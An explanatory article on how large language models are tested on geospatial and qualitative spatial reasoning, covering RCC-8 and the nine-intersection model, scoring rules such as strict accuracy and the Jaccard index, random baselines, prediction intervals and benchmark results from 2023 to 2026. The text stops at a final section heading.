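# How well large language models reason about geospatial relations, and how their limits are measured

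## Geospatial relations and the ways a language model is asked about them

A geospatial relation is a relation between places on the Earth's surface, such as one country bordering another, a city lying north of a river, or a village being near the coast. People usually state such relations in words, without coordinates, and since about 1990 researchers in geography and artificial intelligence have built formal systems for reasoning with them. People now also ask about these relations using large language models (LLMs), programs such as GPT, Claude and Gemini that learn from large collections of text to write replies to prompts. Cohn and Blackwell (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason about the Region Connection Calculus?*, give a practical reason for testing LLMs on this task, which is that users could put their queries in ordinary language if a model could do the work of a purpose-built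 spatial reasoner.

Geospatial relations fall into three families. Topological relations concern contact, overlap or containment, as in the question "Does Kenya border Ethiopia?" Stretching a map printed on a rubber sheet would not change the answer, as long as nobody tore the sheet or glued parts of it together. More precisely, *Topological Relationships* (Clementini, 2025) states that a topological relation is preserved under any homeomorphism, a one-to-one mapping that is continuous in both directions.

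"Which way is Leeds from London?" is a question about a directional relation. Cohn and Renz (2008), in *Qualitative Spatial Representation and Reasoning*, break a direction into a primary object (Leeds), a reference object (London) and a frame of reference, which here is the compass. Rotating the positions of the two cities while keeping the compass fixed would change the answer.

The remaining family is distance. Oxford is about 80 kilometres from London, but there is no agreed threshold for answering "Is Oxford near London?", and a commuter and a walker will set different ones. Formal tests of language models cover distance less than the other families. Cohn and Blackwell (2026) left two distance systems out of *QSTRBench*, a set of 1,806 questions about nine formal systems of space and time, because they found those systems' inferences uninteresting. Most of this field's vocabulary comes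 from topology because it has the best-developed theory of the three families.

### The eight relations of RCC-8

The Region Connection Calculus grew out of philosophical logic. Alfred North Whitehead, and later Bowman Clarke, had tried to describe space by treating regions as basic and constructing points from them, if at all. Cohn and Renz quote Peter Simons, a defender of this tradition, as saying that "no one has ever perceived a point". *A Spatial Logic based on Regions and Connection* (Randell, Cui and Cohn, 1992) gave the theory the form that artificial intelligence researchers adopted.

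It has one undefined relation, C(x, y), "x connects with y", which holds when the two regions, taken together with their edges, share at least one point. Everything else follows by definition:

- x is part of y, P(x, y), when every region that connects with x also connects with y.
- x overlaps y, O(x, y), when some region is part of both.
- x is a proper part of y, PP(x, y), when x is part of y and y is not part of x.

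These yield the eight relations of RCC-8. Exactly one of them holds between any two regions.

| Relation | It holds when | Example (x, then y) | Name in the nine-intersection model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC, disconnected | x and y share no point | Germany, Portugal | disjoint |
| EC, externally connected | x and y touch but do not overlap | Germany, Austria | meet |
| PO, partially overlapping | x and y overlap and neither is part of the other | Yellowstone National Park, Montana | overlap |
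| EQ, equal | x and y coincide | the city of San Francisco, San Francisco County | equal |
| TPP, tangential proper part | x is a proper part of y and touches y's edge | Bavaria, Germany | coveredBy |
| NTPP, non-tangential proper part | x is a proper part of y and stays clear of y's edge | Thuringia, Germany | inside |
| TPPi | y is a TPP of x | Germany, Bavaria | covers |
| NTPPi | y is an NTPP of x | Germany, Thuringia | contains |

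The theory has no separate notion of an edge, so it has to separate TPP from NTPP by other means, and it does so with a third region:

TPP(x, y) ≡ PP(x, y) ∧ ∃z [EC(z, x) ∧ EC(z, y)]

A proper part x of y is tangential if some region z touches both x and y from outside. Bavaria is a tangential proper part of Germany because Austria touches both. Thuringia is not, because its neighbours are all German states, so no region touches both it and Germany from outside.

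### The nine-intersection model and mapping software

The names in the last column come from a system that Max Egenhofer and colleagues developed for geographic databases in the same years. Their nine-intersection model (9IM) starts from points. Every region divides the plane into an interior, a boundary and an exterior. Set the three parts of x against the three parts of y and there are nine intersections, each of them either empty or not. Germany and Austria, which meet, give this matrix:

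| | Interior of Austria | Boundary of Austria | Exterior of Austria |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Interior of Germany** | empty | empty | not empty |
| **Boundary of Germany** | empty | not empty | not empty |
| **Exterior of Germany** | not empty | not empty | not empty |

Each of the nine entries can take two values, so there are 512 possible matrices. Cohn and Renz point out that only eight of them can occur in the plane if each region is in one piece and has no holes. These eight correspond to the relations of RCC-8.

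In 1993 Eliseo Clementini, Paolino Di Felice and Peter van Oosterom extended the model to also record the dimension of the intersection in each entry: 0 for points, 1 for lines, 2 for areas, and F (for "false") for no intersection. Reading the matrix of this dimensionally extended version, DE-9IM, row by row gives a string of nine characters, which is FF2F11212 for Germany and Austria.

Mapping software needs definitions this exact. A geographic database stores borders as long lists of coordinates, but its users want to know which states border New Mexico, or which ones the Mississippi crosses. Clementini gives short programs for both queries. The software has to translate the word "border" into a computation, and every program should use the same one. The Open Geospatial Consortium (OGC), which sets the industry's standards, therefore adopted the DE-9IM strings and a set of named relations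 such as Touches, Within and Overlaps. Some software supports several vocabularies. Apache Jena, a toolkit for querying linked data, accepts the OGC's names, Egenhofer's and those of RCC-8.

### Three hard cases

The relation between Lesotho and South Africa is EC, because the two countries share a border but no territory. People readily say in conversation that Lesotho is "inside" South Africa, since South Africa surrounds it. But under the definition of P, Lesotho would be part of South Africa only if every region that connects with Lesotho also connected with South Africa. The town of Thaba-Tseka, in Lesotho's central highlands, connects with Lesotho but not with South Africa, which rules out both TPP and NTPP.

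The nine-intersection model handles this case less well, because South Africa has a hole and the original model excludes regions with holes. Computing the matrix for Lesotho and South Africa anyway gives FF2F1F212, which differs by one character from the string for Germany and Austria. That character is F because Lesotho's whole boundary lies on South Africa's boundary, so none of it lies in South Africa's exterior. None of the standard eight matrices has this pattern. The OGC's Touches still gives the right result because, as MapGuide's *Touches* explains, it requires only that the two interiors do not intersect and that the shapes share at least one point. RCC-8 also covers this case, since it allows regions with holes and regions in several pieces. Real countries often have such shapes, as Germany does with its islands.

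Arizona and Colorado touch at one point, the Four Corners, where Utah and New Mexico also meet. Connection in RCC-8 needs only a single shared point, so this relation is also EC, and in the nine-intersection model it is "meet". Only DE-9IM distinguishes it from a border along a line. The DE-9IM string for the two states is FF2F01212, with a 0 in the middle where the string for Germany and Austria has a 1, and Clementini uses this string to find the American states that touch only at a corner. In everyday English, "border" is ambiguous here. Someone who denies that Arizona borders Colorado probably takes the word to mean a shared line, which is reasonable. If a test doesn't define the word, the question of whether the two states border each other has two defensible answers.

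The official meaning of "within" differs from the one many readers would guess. MapGuide's *Within*, a reference page for a web-mapping platform, reproduces the OGC's rule that A is within B if their interiors intersect and no part of A lies in B's exterior. Contact between the two boundaries "does not matter". Safe Software's *Spatial Relations Defined* says of the same relation, "It is possible for the boundaries to intersect." Under this rule, Bavaria, which touches Germany's border, is within Germany, and so are Thuringia, which does not touch it, and Germany itself. In RCC-8 terms, "within" covers TPP, NTPP and EQ. NTPP, like "inside" in the nine-intersection model, forbids any contact with the edge, so a test writer who treats "within" as a synonym for NTPP will mark correct answers wrong.

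### Converse, composition and conceptual neighbourhood

Tests of reasoning rarely stop at naming the relation between two regions. They ask for one of three inferences.

The converse of a relation describes the same situation with the two regions in reverse order. If Bavaria is TPP to Germany, Germany is TPPi to Bavaria. DC, EC, PO and EQ are symmetric, so each is its own converse. In the nine-intersection model, swapping the rows of the matrix with its columns gives the converse.

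Composition takes the relation of x to y and the relation of y to z, and gives the set of relations that can hold between x and z. Suppose that x is a TPP of y and that y is EC to z. Since x is part of y, and y shares no territory with z, x and z cannot overlap. This rules out PO, EQ, TPP, NTPP, TPPi and NTPPi, leaving DC and EC. Both are possible, as the map of Europe shows. Bavaria is a TPP of Germany, and Germany is EC to both Austria and Denmark, but Bavaria is EC to Austria and DC from Denmark. The composition of TPP and EC is therefore the set {DC, EC}.

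A complete answer to the abstract question about x, y and z lists every relation the two premises allow. A person who knows the map will want to answer only "EC", because that is the true relation between Bavaria and Austria, but the premises do not contain that information. "EC" alone is therefore incomplete, and whether it should get any credit is a scoring decision.

A composition table lists the result for every pair of relations, which for RCC-8 makes 64 cells. Some cells allow only one relation, while others allow several or all eight. Changing TPP to NTPP in the example leaves DC as the only possible answer, as with Thuringia, which touches none of Germany's neighbours. Composing DC with DC allows all eight relations, because two regions that are both disconnected from a third may stand in any relation to each other. If either premise is EQ, the answer is the other premise.

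The conceptual neighbourhood of a relation is the set of relations that can directly follow it as regions move or change shape continuously. Two separate regions that drift together must touch before they overlap, so DC has EC as its only neighbour, and EC has DC and PO. PO has four neighbours: EC, TPP, TPPi and, less obviously, EQ. If one disc lies exactly on another of the same size and slides sideways, the discs go straight from coinciding to partly overlapping, without either becoming a proper part of the other.

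For the nine-intersection model, the nearest equivalent is topological distance, the number of matrix entries in which two relations differ. Cohn and Blackwell describe the resulting network as that of RCC-8 without the links from EQ to PO, NTPP and NTPPi. This holds for EQ, since "equal" differs from "covers" and "coveredBy" in three entries, from "inside" and "contains" in four, and from "overlap" in six. The match is less exact elsewhere. Their prompt asks for the relations at the least non-zero distance, and "meet" differs from "disjoint" in one entry but from "overlap" in three. Read strictly, the prompt gives "meet" only one closest relation, while its RCC-8 counterpart, EC, has two neighbours. The discrepancy is small, but a model that follows the prompt literally could be marked wrong because of it.

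### Four forms of question

The same relation can reach a model in very different dress, and the form of the question decides which ability it mainly calls on.

The most austere questions use abstract symbols and no geography. In their 2024 experiments, Cohn and Blackwell began each prompt by defining every relation in a sentence (TPP, for instance, "means that x is part of y and touches y's boundary"). They then asked, for example, which relationships are possible between x and z if DC(x, y) and DC(y, z). The definitions are enough in principle, but a model may already have read the composition table, since RCC-8 has a large literature. To make that less useful, Cohn and Blackwell repeated all the questions with the relations renamed and RCC-8 not mentioned. DC became *fablon*, EC became *narkil* and TPP became *zorpin*. Some versions of their later benchmark replace the definitions with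 small diagrams made of letters. XXXXYYYY stands for EC, and YBBY, where B marks space that both regions occupy, stands for NTPP.

A question can instead name real places, such as "What is the relation between Arizona and Colorado?" The prompt doesn't supply the facts needed to answer, so the model has to recall the relation directly ("the two states meet at the Four Corners") or infer it from other facts it has learned, such as the rough position of each state. Most people would ask a geographic question this way, but wrong answers are hardest to diagnose in this form because the model may lack the fact, or may have it and misapply the definition of the relation.

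Coordinates supply the facts in full and leave a computation. The usual notation is well-known text (WKT), which writes a shape as a word followed by its corner points. The OGC's GeoSPARQL standard has the example "Point(-83.38 33.95)", longitude before latitude, which is a spot in Athens, Georgia. Under another reference system in the same standard the latitude comes first, and anyone who mixes up the two conventions moves Athens to Antarctica. A polygon lists its corners in order and repeats the first one at the end, and a second list inside the same polygon cuts a hole. A toy version of South Africa and Lesotho looks like this:

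```
POLYGON((0 0, 10 0, 10 10, 0 10, 0 0), (4 4, 6 4, 6 6, 4 6, 4 4))
POLYGON((4 4, 6 4, 6 6, 4 6, 4 4))
```

The small square exactly fills the hole in the large one, so the relation is EC. Without the second list in the first line, the large square would have no hole and the small square would be an NTPP of it. The relation therefore depends on five pairs of numbers that a careless reader could mistake for a repetition. This calculation is routine for mapping software, but a language model that can't call such a tool must do the geometry in text.

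The last form describes a scene in words and asks about it. For example, a hiker walks a kilometre east from a hut to a bridge, then a kilometre north to a chapel, and the model is asked which direction the chapel is from the hut. The places are fictional, so the model can't recall facts about them, and the question includes no table of definitions. The model has to keep track of positions and combine the steps into one answer, which here is north-east. Test writers can make such a question harder by adding steps or describing them out of order.

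The form of a question only roughly indicates which ability it tests. A model might answer "which way is Leeds from London?" by recalling the two cities' latitudes and longitudes and comparing them, which turns a question about named places into a small computation. Given a list of coordinates, it might recognise the outline of a real country and answer from what it has read about that country. Two tests of "spatial reasoning" may therefore have little in common, and a high score on one form of question is weak evidence about performance on another.

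### How the prompt and the type of model vary

Researchers also choose how much help to give. A zero-shot prompt contains the question and any definitions it needs, but no solved examples. A few-shot prompt adds a few solved examples before the question, such as two or three compositions, so that the model can pick up the pattern. A chain-of-thought prompt asks the model to write out intermediate steps before answering. For the composition of TPP and EC, the model might eliminate the six overlapping relations, then check that both remaining relations are possible.

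Cohn and Blackwell kept their 2024 prompts zero-shot and plain because they wanted to test the models, not to find the wording that gave the best results. The only exception was a fixed format for the final answer, so that a program could find it. They also asked each question in a separate conversation so that earlier answers could not influence later ones.

Reasoning models have blurred the distinction between a plain prompt and a chain-of-thought prompt. These are language models with extra training to write out long working before they answer, whether or not the user asks for it. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was an early example, and the leading models of 2026 generally work this way or can switch to it. On the questions of *QSTRBench*, where the answer is at most a short list of relation names, GPT-5 produced an average of 4,149 tokens (words or pieces of words) per question. Many models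 now have a setting for how much working they do, and some adjust the amount to the question, so a model's name alone no longer shows how much working went into its answer.

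## How answers are scored

The choice of scoring rule can double how far a model appears to fall short of a perfect score. In their 2024 experiments, Cohn and Blackwell asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet 49 composition questions about RCC-8, 30 times each. The model scored 0.69 out of 1 under their rule, which gave partial credit, but only 34.9% of the 1,470 answers were completely right.

### One answer, three scores

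Strict accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers exactly right. On a composition question, the model has to name every relation in the correct set and no others.

The Jaccard index gives partial credit. It divides the number of relations that the two sets share by the number that appear in at least one of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index divides the number of relations that the model's set and the correct set share by the number of distinct relations in the two sets combined. If the correct answer is {DC, EC}, answering {DC} scores 1/2 and {DC, EC, PO} scores 2/3. When each set holds a single relation, the index is either 0 or 1 and equals strict accuracy.

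Neighbourhood distance measures how wrong an answer is. It is the number of steps on the shortest path through the conceptual neighbourhood from the relation the model gave to the correct one, so a correct answer scores 0. The longest such path in RCC-8 has four steps, for example from DC through EC, PO and TPP to NTPP. In *Evaluating Intrinsic Geospatial Topological Reasoning in LLMs*, Xie, Hsu and colleagues (2025) reported both this distance and strict accuracy for a test on American states and time zones.

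In one reply, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly worked out that the composition of DC with DC allows all eight relations. In its final list, however, it wrote two of them with the arguments reversed, as TPPi(z, x) and NTPPi(z, x). These mean the same as TPP(x, z) and NTPP(x, z), which were already on the list, so the reply named only six different relations.

The answer omits TPPi and NTPPi but matches the other six relations, so it earns 0 under strict scoring and 6/8, or 0.75, by the Jaccard index. Neighbourhood distance applies to single relations, but it can be extended to sets by counting the steps from each relation that appears in either set to the nearest member of the other set, then averaging. TPPi is one step from PO and NTPPi is one step from EQ, so the average is a quarter of a step, which looks like a very small error.

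A grader who ignored the order of x and z would have found all eight names and given full marks. Of Claude's 1,470 answers, 288 included at least one reversed relation, so the score depends partly on how the grader reads the notation, whether or not partial credit is allowed.

### Whether near misses deserve credit

For their 2026 benchmark, Cohn and Blackwell abandoned the Jaccard index as "too generous" and scored answers strictly. Two existing programs, GQR and SparQ, would answer every question in the benchmark correctly once someone had translated it into their notation, and Cohn and Blackwell reasoned that a language model meant to replace them should meet the same standard.

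That is a good reason if the answers are used in further reasoning. A spatial reasoner uses the result of one composition as a premise for the next. If an early answer leaves out the relation that actually holds, everything the reasoner derives afterwards could be false, even if that answer was nearly correct.

Strict scoring doesn't show how far off wrong answers are. In the zero-shot part of the test by Xie and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 got 76 of 160 questions right and GPT-4.1 got 74, which is practically a tie. But Claude's wrong answers were off by an average of 1.4 steps, against 1.1 for GPT-4.1, a difference that might matter to someone choosing between the two.

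In composition questions, adding a wrong relation is a different kind of error from omitting a correct one, and the Jaccard index doesn't solve this problem either. Suppose again that the correct set is {DC, EC}. The answer {DC, EC, PO} is less precise than it could be but still true, because it includes the actual relation, whereas {DC} rules out EC, which is possible. Cohn and Blackwell found that most models omitted more relations than they wrongly added, while the best ones tended to do the opposite. On its high reasoning setting, GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, added about 245 wrong relations and omitted 138 per run of the composition questions.

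Strict accuracy seems the better main score, reported alongside counts of additions and omissions. Cohn and Blackwell published every reply, so readers can calculate the other measures without rerunning a model.

### What guessing would earn

A score is hard to interpret without knowing what random guessing would score. When the answer is a single relation, as it is for the converse of a relation, a random choice among n relations is right 1/n of the time. RCC-8 has eight relations, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

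When the answer to a question is a set of relations, it can be any non-empty subset of the n relations, so there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible answers. A random guess is therefore exactly right with probability 1/(2ⁿ − 1). For RCC-8, where n = 8, this is 1/255, or about 0.4%.

Under Jaccard scoring, the same random guess scores much higher, because a random set contains about half of the relations and usually overlaps the correct one. Its average score is about 1/2 when all eight relations are correct and 1/8 when only one is. The average over the 49 composition questions of 2024 is about 0.30, close to the guess rate of 0.31 that Cohn and Blackwell reported.

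A program with no spatial reasoning could still beat random guessing by listing all eight relations for every question. It would get three of the 49 questions exactly right and partial credit on all the others.

| Source of the answers | Strict accuracy | Mean Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Random set of relations | 0.4% | 0.30 |
| "All eight", every time | 6.1% | 0.45 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.2% | 0.33 |
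| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.9% | 0.69 |

The program that always prints the same eight names beats GPT-3.5 Turbo on both the Jaccard index and strict accuracy, although GPT-3.5 Turbo looks barely better than chance on the first and eight times better than chance on the second. The fixed answer would also have beaten Llama 3 70B, which scored 0.43 on the Jaccard index. This is probably the strongest argument against using the index alone, since a program with no understanding can score 0.45, which looks like partial understanding.

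Strict scoring has the opposite weakness, because almost any model can beat random guessing. In a system with 22 relations, a randomly chosen set is right only about once in 4.2 million attempts. Converse questions can also be answered fairly well with a fixed strategy. Four of the eight RCC-8 relations are symmetric, so repeating the relation in the question is right half the time, compared with one time in eight for random guessing. Cohn and Blackwell point this out in their 2026 paper and add that the models they tested scored well above this 50% baseline.

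### Why the 2024 and 2026 scores do not share a scale

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.69 from 2024 can't be compared with a 2026 score to measure two years of progress. The 2024 figure is a Jaccard average with a floor near 0.3, while the 2026 figure is the share of answers that are exactly right, with a floor near zero. No formula converts one into the other, because the same Jaccard average can come from a few badly wrong answers or many slightly flawed ones.

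The tests differ as well. Cohn and Blackwell left out compositions involving EQ in 2024 because they considered them too easy, but included them in 2026, which raised the number of RCC-8 compositions from 49 to 64. They also reworded the definitions. Part of any change in the scores would therefore come from the changes to the questions.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Reason about Spatial Relations?*, Gardelakos, Kyriakopoulos and colleagues (2025) reported 99.57% for OpenAI's o3 on the RCC-8 compositions, which is also a Jaccard average. They asked each of the 64 questions three times. The missing 0.43% could be one answer that was mostly wrong, or as many as six that were each off by a single relation, so o3's strict accuracy was between 96.9% and 99.5%. The choice of scoring rule matters much less near the top of the scale than in the middle, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet was.

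In the same tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes used up its token limit while working and returned nothing, which was counted as an empty set and scored 0. It averaged 88.55% on the ordinary questions but 97.21% on the version with invented relation names, where its working fitted within the limit. Scoring a missing answer as 0 is reasonable because the user gets no answer whatever the cause, but the lower average is poor evidence of how well the model understands RCC-8.

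### Repeats and the prediction interval

A model can answer the same question differently at different times. It produces each token by computing a probability for every candidate and then drawing one. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws a candidate other than the most probable one. At a temperature of zero, the model should always take the most probable candidate. Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random generator, should make any random draws repeat.

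In practice, the answers still vary. In *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024) tested six models on two sets of compass-direction questions, one of 100 and one of 5,760. No combination of settings made all of the models deterministic. The likely cause is that cloud services split the work among many processors, which finish in an unpredictable order. Because computers round their sums, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. That difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and the rest of the reply may then differ. The one model the researchers ran on their own computer, a small version of Llama 3, gave identical answers every time once they fixed the seed.

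The model's settings and provider can also affect its average score. With temperature zero and a fixed seed, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on the larger set rose from 0.55 to 0.59. Across 90 runs of the smaller set, the same model averaged 0.833 through Microsoft's service and 0.840 through OpenAI's, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.013).

Blackwell and colleagues therefore recommend running a test several times and reporting a prediction interval, the range in which the average of a future set of runs should fall:

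x̄ ± t · s · √(1/n + 1/n′)

Here x̄ is the average score over n runs, s is the standard deviation of the n scores, and n′ is the number of future runs. The factor t comes from Student's t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom and is large when n is small. The researchers set n′ equal to n because they wanted to know what someone repeating the whole exercise would find. This makes the interval √2 times as wide as the usual confidence interval, which estimates the model's true average rather than the average of future runs.

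In three runs of *QSTRBench* on the high reasoning setting, GPT-5.2 got 1,659, 1,666 and 1,663 of the 1,806 questions right.

- The average is 1,662.7 questions, so x̄ = 0.9206.
- The standard deviation is 3.51 questions, so s = 0.00194.
- For three runs and a 95% interval, t = 4.303.
- The square root of 1/3 + 1/3 is 0.816.

Multiplying the last three numbers gives 0.007. Three further runs should therefore average between 91.4% and 92.7%.

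A smaller test gives a much less precise result. On the 80 RCC-8 questions, GPT-5 got 74, 75 and 77 right in its three runs, and the same formula gives 94.2% plus or minus 6.7 points. The upper end is above 100%, which is impossible, so the formula clearly works poorly with three runs of so few questions. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), a study of a programming benchmark, cites a related warning by Bowyer and colleagues that intervals based on the central limit theorem fail on small benchmarks.

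Repeating a test averages out only the variation between repeats of the same question. In that programming benchmark, most of the variation in scores was between different questions, with intraclass correlations between 0.59 and 0.95. Variation between questions matters little for measuring how a model does on the RCC-8 composition table, because the test contains the entire table, but it matters a great deal if someone treats the table as a sample of spatial reasoning in general.

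The number of repeats usually depends on cost. Blackwell and colleagues found that, at temperature zero with a fixed seed, three repeats were nearly always enough to reduce the full width of the interval to 0.01. Many reasoning models don't let the user set the temperature, and one run of *QSTRBench* with OpenAI's o1 cost about $560. Cohn and Blackwell could afford only one run for some models, and they call those comparisons indicative.

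### Right on average and right every time

A model can have a narrow interval around its average score and still answer individual questions differently from run to run. RCC-22 is a finer version of RCC-8 that also records whether each region lies inside, partly inside or outside the hollows of the other. GPT-5.2 on its high setting answered 407, 415 and 408 of the 528 RCC-22 questions correctly in three runs, an average of 78%, but Cohn and Blackwell found that it answered only 67% of the questions correctly in all three.

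The model averaged 78% accuracy and answered 67% of the questions correctly in all three runs. That share would have been about 47% (0.78 cubed) if its errors had fallen on random questions each time, and 78% if it had always failed the same questions. The actual figure is closer to 78%, so most of its failures were stable and a smaller part varied between runs. Cohn and Blackwell suggest that the unstable answers may be guesses.

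Asking a model the same question twice can reveal an error, because if the two answers differ, at least one is wrong. Matching answers may still both be wrong, as when GPT-5.2 left EQ out of the neighbours of PO in all three of its RCC-8 runs.

The same pattern appears outside spatial questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to answer all four variants in a group correctly on four tries each. If errors were independent, a model that was right 97% of the time would get all 16 tries right only about 61% of the time, so the errors here also clustered on particular questions.

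### What the average hides

The nine formal systems in *QSTRBench* have unequal numbers of questions. A system with n relations has n² questions about composition, n about converses and n about conceptual neighbours. Doubling the number of relations therefore roughly quadruples a system's weight in the total. The last column shows GPT-5.2's average over three runs on the high setting.

| System | Subject | Relations | Compositions | All questions | GPT-5.2 right |
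|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Algebra | moments in time | 3 | 9 | 15 | 100% |
| Interval Algebra | periods of time | 13 | 169 | 195 | 98.8% |
| INDU | periods and their lengths | 25 | 625 | 675 | 98.0% |
| RCC-5 | regions, ignoring contact at edges | 5 | 25 | 35 | 95.2% |
| RCC-8 | regions | 8 | 64 | 80 | 95.0% |
| RCC-22 | regions with hollows | 22 | 484 | 528 | 77.7% |
| Nine-intersection model | regions | 8 | 64 | 80 | 95.0% |
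| Cardinal direction calculus | compass directions between points | 9 | 81 | 99 | 100% |
| STAR | directions by numbered sector | 9 | 81 | 99 | 100% |
| Total | | 102 | 1,602 | 1,806 | 92.1% |

The first three systems concern time, and they supply 885 of the 1,806 questions. GPT-5.2 got 98.2% of those right but only 86.1% of the 921 spatial questions, so its overall score of 92.1% overstates how well it did on space. Almost all of the gap between the time and spatial scores comes from RCC-22, and without it the spatial score is 97.5%.

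GPT-5.2's score of 92.1% is a micro-average, which counts every question equally. A macro-average is the average of the groups' scores, so small groups count as much as large ones. Cohn and Blackwell chose the micro-average for its simplicity and mention macro-averages as an alternative. Calculated from their published counts, GPT-5.2's macro-average across the nine systems is 95.5%. It is higher because RCC-22 makes up a ninth of the total instead of nearly a third.

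Giving equal weight to the three types of question has the opposite effect. The 102 neighbourhood questions make up less than 6% of the benchmark, but over the three runs GPT-5.2 answered them incorrectly at least 116 times out of 306. With this weighting, it scores at most 85%.

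## Deriving one topological relation from others: the RCC-8 tests

RCC-8 is well suited to testing language models because its eight definitions fit in a short prompt and the correct composition table has been in print since the 1990s. In the simplest version, the prompt uses the relations' standard names and defines each one. A model can work out the answers or recall them, and a high score alone does not show which it did.

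### ChatGPT-4 in 2023

Cohn (2023) ran the first test of this kind in *An Evaluation of ChatGPT-4's Qualitative Spatial Reasoning Capabilities in RCC-8*. Cohn named the calculus and defined its eight relations in an opening message, then asked 49 composition questions in the same conversation, each once. Compositions with EQ were left out as trivial.

If x and z are both disconnected from y, any of the eight relations can hold between x and z. For example, Bavaria is part of Germany, and both are disconnected from Portugal. Asked in the opening question which relations were possible, ChatGPT-4 answered only DC or EC and wrongly ruled out the rest because they would "imply some level of connection between x and z through y".

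Cohn scored every answer as eight yes-or-no decisions, one for each relation, which makes 392 decisions in all. ChatGPT-4 got 282 of them right, or 71.9%, but a program that answered {DC, EC, PO} to every question would get 241 right, or 61.5%, because those three relations are possible in at least half of the cells and the others in fewer. ChatGPT-4 also completed 11 of the 49 cells without a mistake, which is better evidence that it was doing some reasoning, since the fixed answer would complete none.

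### The relation people think of first

When several relations are possible, people tend to think of one before the others. Ragni, Tseden and Knauff (2007), in *Cross-Cultural Similarities in Topological Reasoning*, asked German and Mongolian speakers to compose RCC-8 relations without drawing anything. Cohn reports that between 30% and 87.5% of people gave the most popular answer, depending on the question, where random choice among eight relations would give 12.5%. Both groups chose DC whenever the premises allowed it. They differed slightly in other preferences, with Mongolian speakers preferring PO to NTPPi and German speakers preferring NTPPi to PO.

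The usual explanation is that people build the simplest arrangement that fits the premises, and two separate regions are simpler to picture than two overlapping ones. This preference describes how people think, so a model that doesn't share it makes a logical error only if it picks a relation that the premises rule out, as people sometimes did too.

Cohn gave ChatGPT-4 the same 49 pairs and asked for its single preferred relation. It matched the overall human preference for 20 pairs and one language group's preference for three more. The premises allow DC for 29 of the 49 pairs, and ChatGPT-4 chose it for 19. For most of the others it repeated a relation from the question, answering EC to questions that began with EC and PO to questions that began with PO. It sometimes defended its choice as the "safest" or most cautious one, rather than the simplest.

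Cohn counted seven impossible choices by ChatGPT-4, and his table seems to contain an eighth. For EC followed by NTPP, the model gave EC as the preferred relation. But Thuringia, for example, lies inside Germany without touching its border, so any region that touches Thuringia from outside must share territory with Germany, which EC rules out.

Most of the impossible choices involved TPPi or NTPPi. In one, ChatGPT-4 had to compose EC(x, y) with NTPPi(y, z). The only possible answer is DC, as with Austria (x), Germany (y) and Thuringia (z). ChatGPT-4 read NTPPi(y, z) backwards, as if Germany were inside Thuringia, and concluded that x and z probably touch. In another, TPPi followed by TPPi, it correctly worked out that z is part of x but then wrote TPP(x, z), which means that x is part of z. If x is Germany, y is Bavaria and z is Upper Bavaria, this answer would make Germany part of Upper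 Bavaria.

ChatGPT-4 did not choose TPPi or NTPPi in any of its 49 answers, so it got the four cells that allow only those relations wrong. Its written reasoning suggests that it often worked out the correct arrangement of the regions but confused which region was which when naming the relation.

### Neighbours in 2023

Cohn also asked ChatGPT-4 for the conceptual neighbours of each of the eight relations. Each relation has seven candidates, for a total of 56 decisions, and ChatGPT-4 got 51 right. Four of its eight lists were completely correct.

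Any continuous change can run backwards, so if one relation can turn directly into another, the reverse must also be possible. All five of ChatGPT-4's errors broke this rule, even though it gave all the answers in the same conversation. It correctly listed EQ among the relations that NTPP and NTPPi can turn directly into, but left both off the list for EQ. It also wrongly allowed PO to turn directly into DC, which skips the moment of contact, and NTPP and NTPPi to turn directly into PO. It had correctly ruled out all three of these changes in the opposite direction.

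The earlier model did get the link between partial overlap (PO) and equality (EQ) right in both directions, but a much stronger model missed it two years later.

### Six models in 2024

Results from a single conversation with a single model depend a lot on chance. In 2024, Cohn and Blackwell put the same three kinds of question to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and repeated the composition questions 30 times.

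Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on the compositions, with a Jaccard average of 0.69. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.50, only slightly above the score for always answering with all eight relations. Gardelakos and colleagues describe the 2024 results as poor on all three tasks: composition, agreement with human preferences, and neighbours. As they point out, the composition table is hard for people too, and few could fill in its 49 cells without pencil and paper.

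The 2024 models again showed a bias against the converse relations, TPPi and NTPPi. Some of this bias may come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's tendency to swap x and z, because a grading program that rejects TPPi(z, x) also records TPPi(x, z) as missing. But ChatGPT-4 had earlier made the same kind of mistake in full sentences, which no program graded, so notation is unlikely to explain all of the bias.

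### Reasoning models reach the top of the table

Scores rose sharply once companies began training models to write out their reasoning at length. In 2025, Gardelakos and colleagues tested seven such models with the prompt template from the 2024 experiments. They covered all 64 cells and stopped repeating the tests on a model once its prediction interval had narrowed to a few percentage points.

| Model | Mean Jaccard index on the RCC-8 compositions |
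|---|---|
| o3 | 99.57% |
| Grok 3 mini | 98.21% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.55% |

These figures come from the paper's results table. The paper's introduction and conclusion give 99.66% for o3 on RCC-8, but the results section gives that figure for compass directions. Gemini 2.5 Flash came last largely because of its empty replies.

The 2025 test was slightly easier than the one Claude 3.5 Sonnet took because it included the 15 cells with EQ. If Claude had got all 15 right, its average would have risen only from 0.69 to about 0.76, so most of o3's lead is a real improvement.

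Gardelakos and colleagues concluded that the models had no bias towards or against particular relations, because the errors were spread fairly evenly. Their counts don't fully support this. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly added NTPP 35 times, more than any model added any other relation, and Cohn and Blackwell later cited the same paper as evidence of such a bias. The question hardly applies to o3, which made almost no errors of any kind.

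### From 0.06 to 0.92

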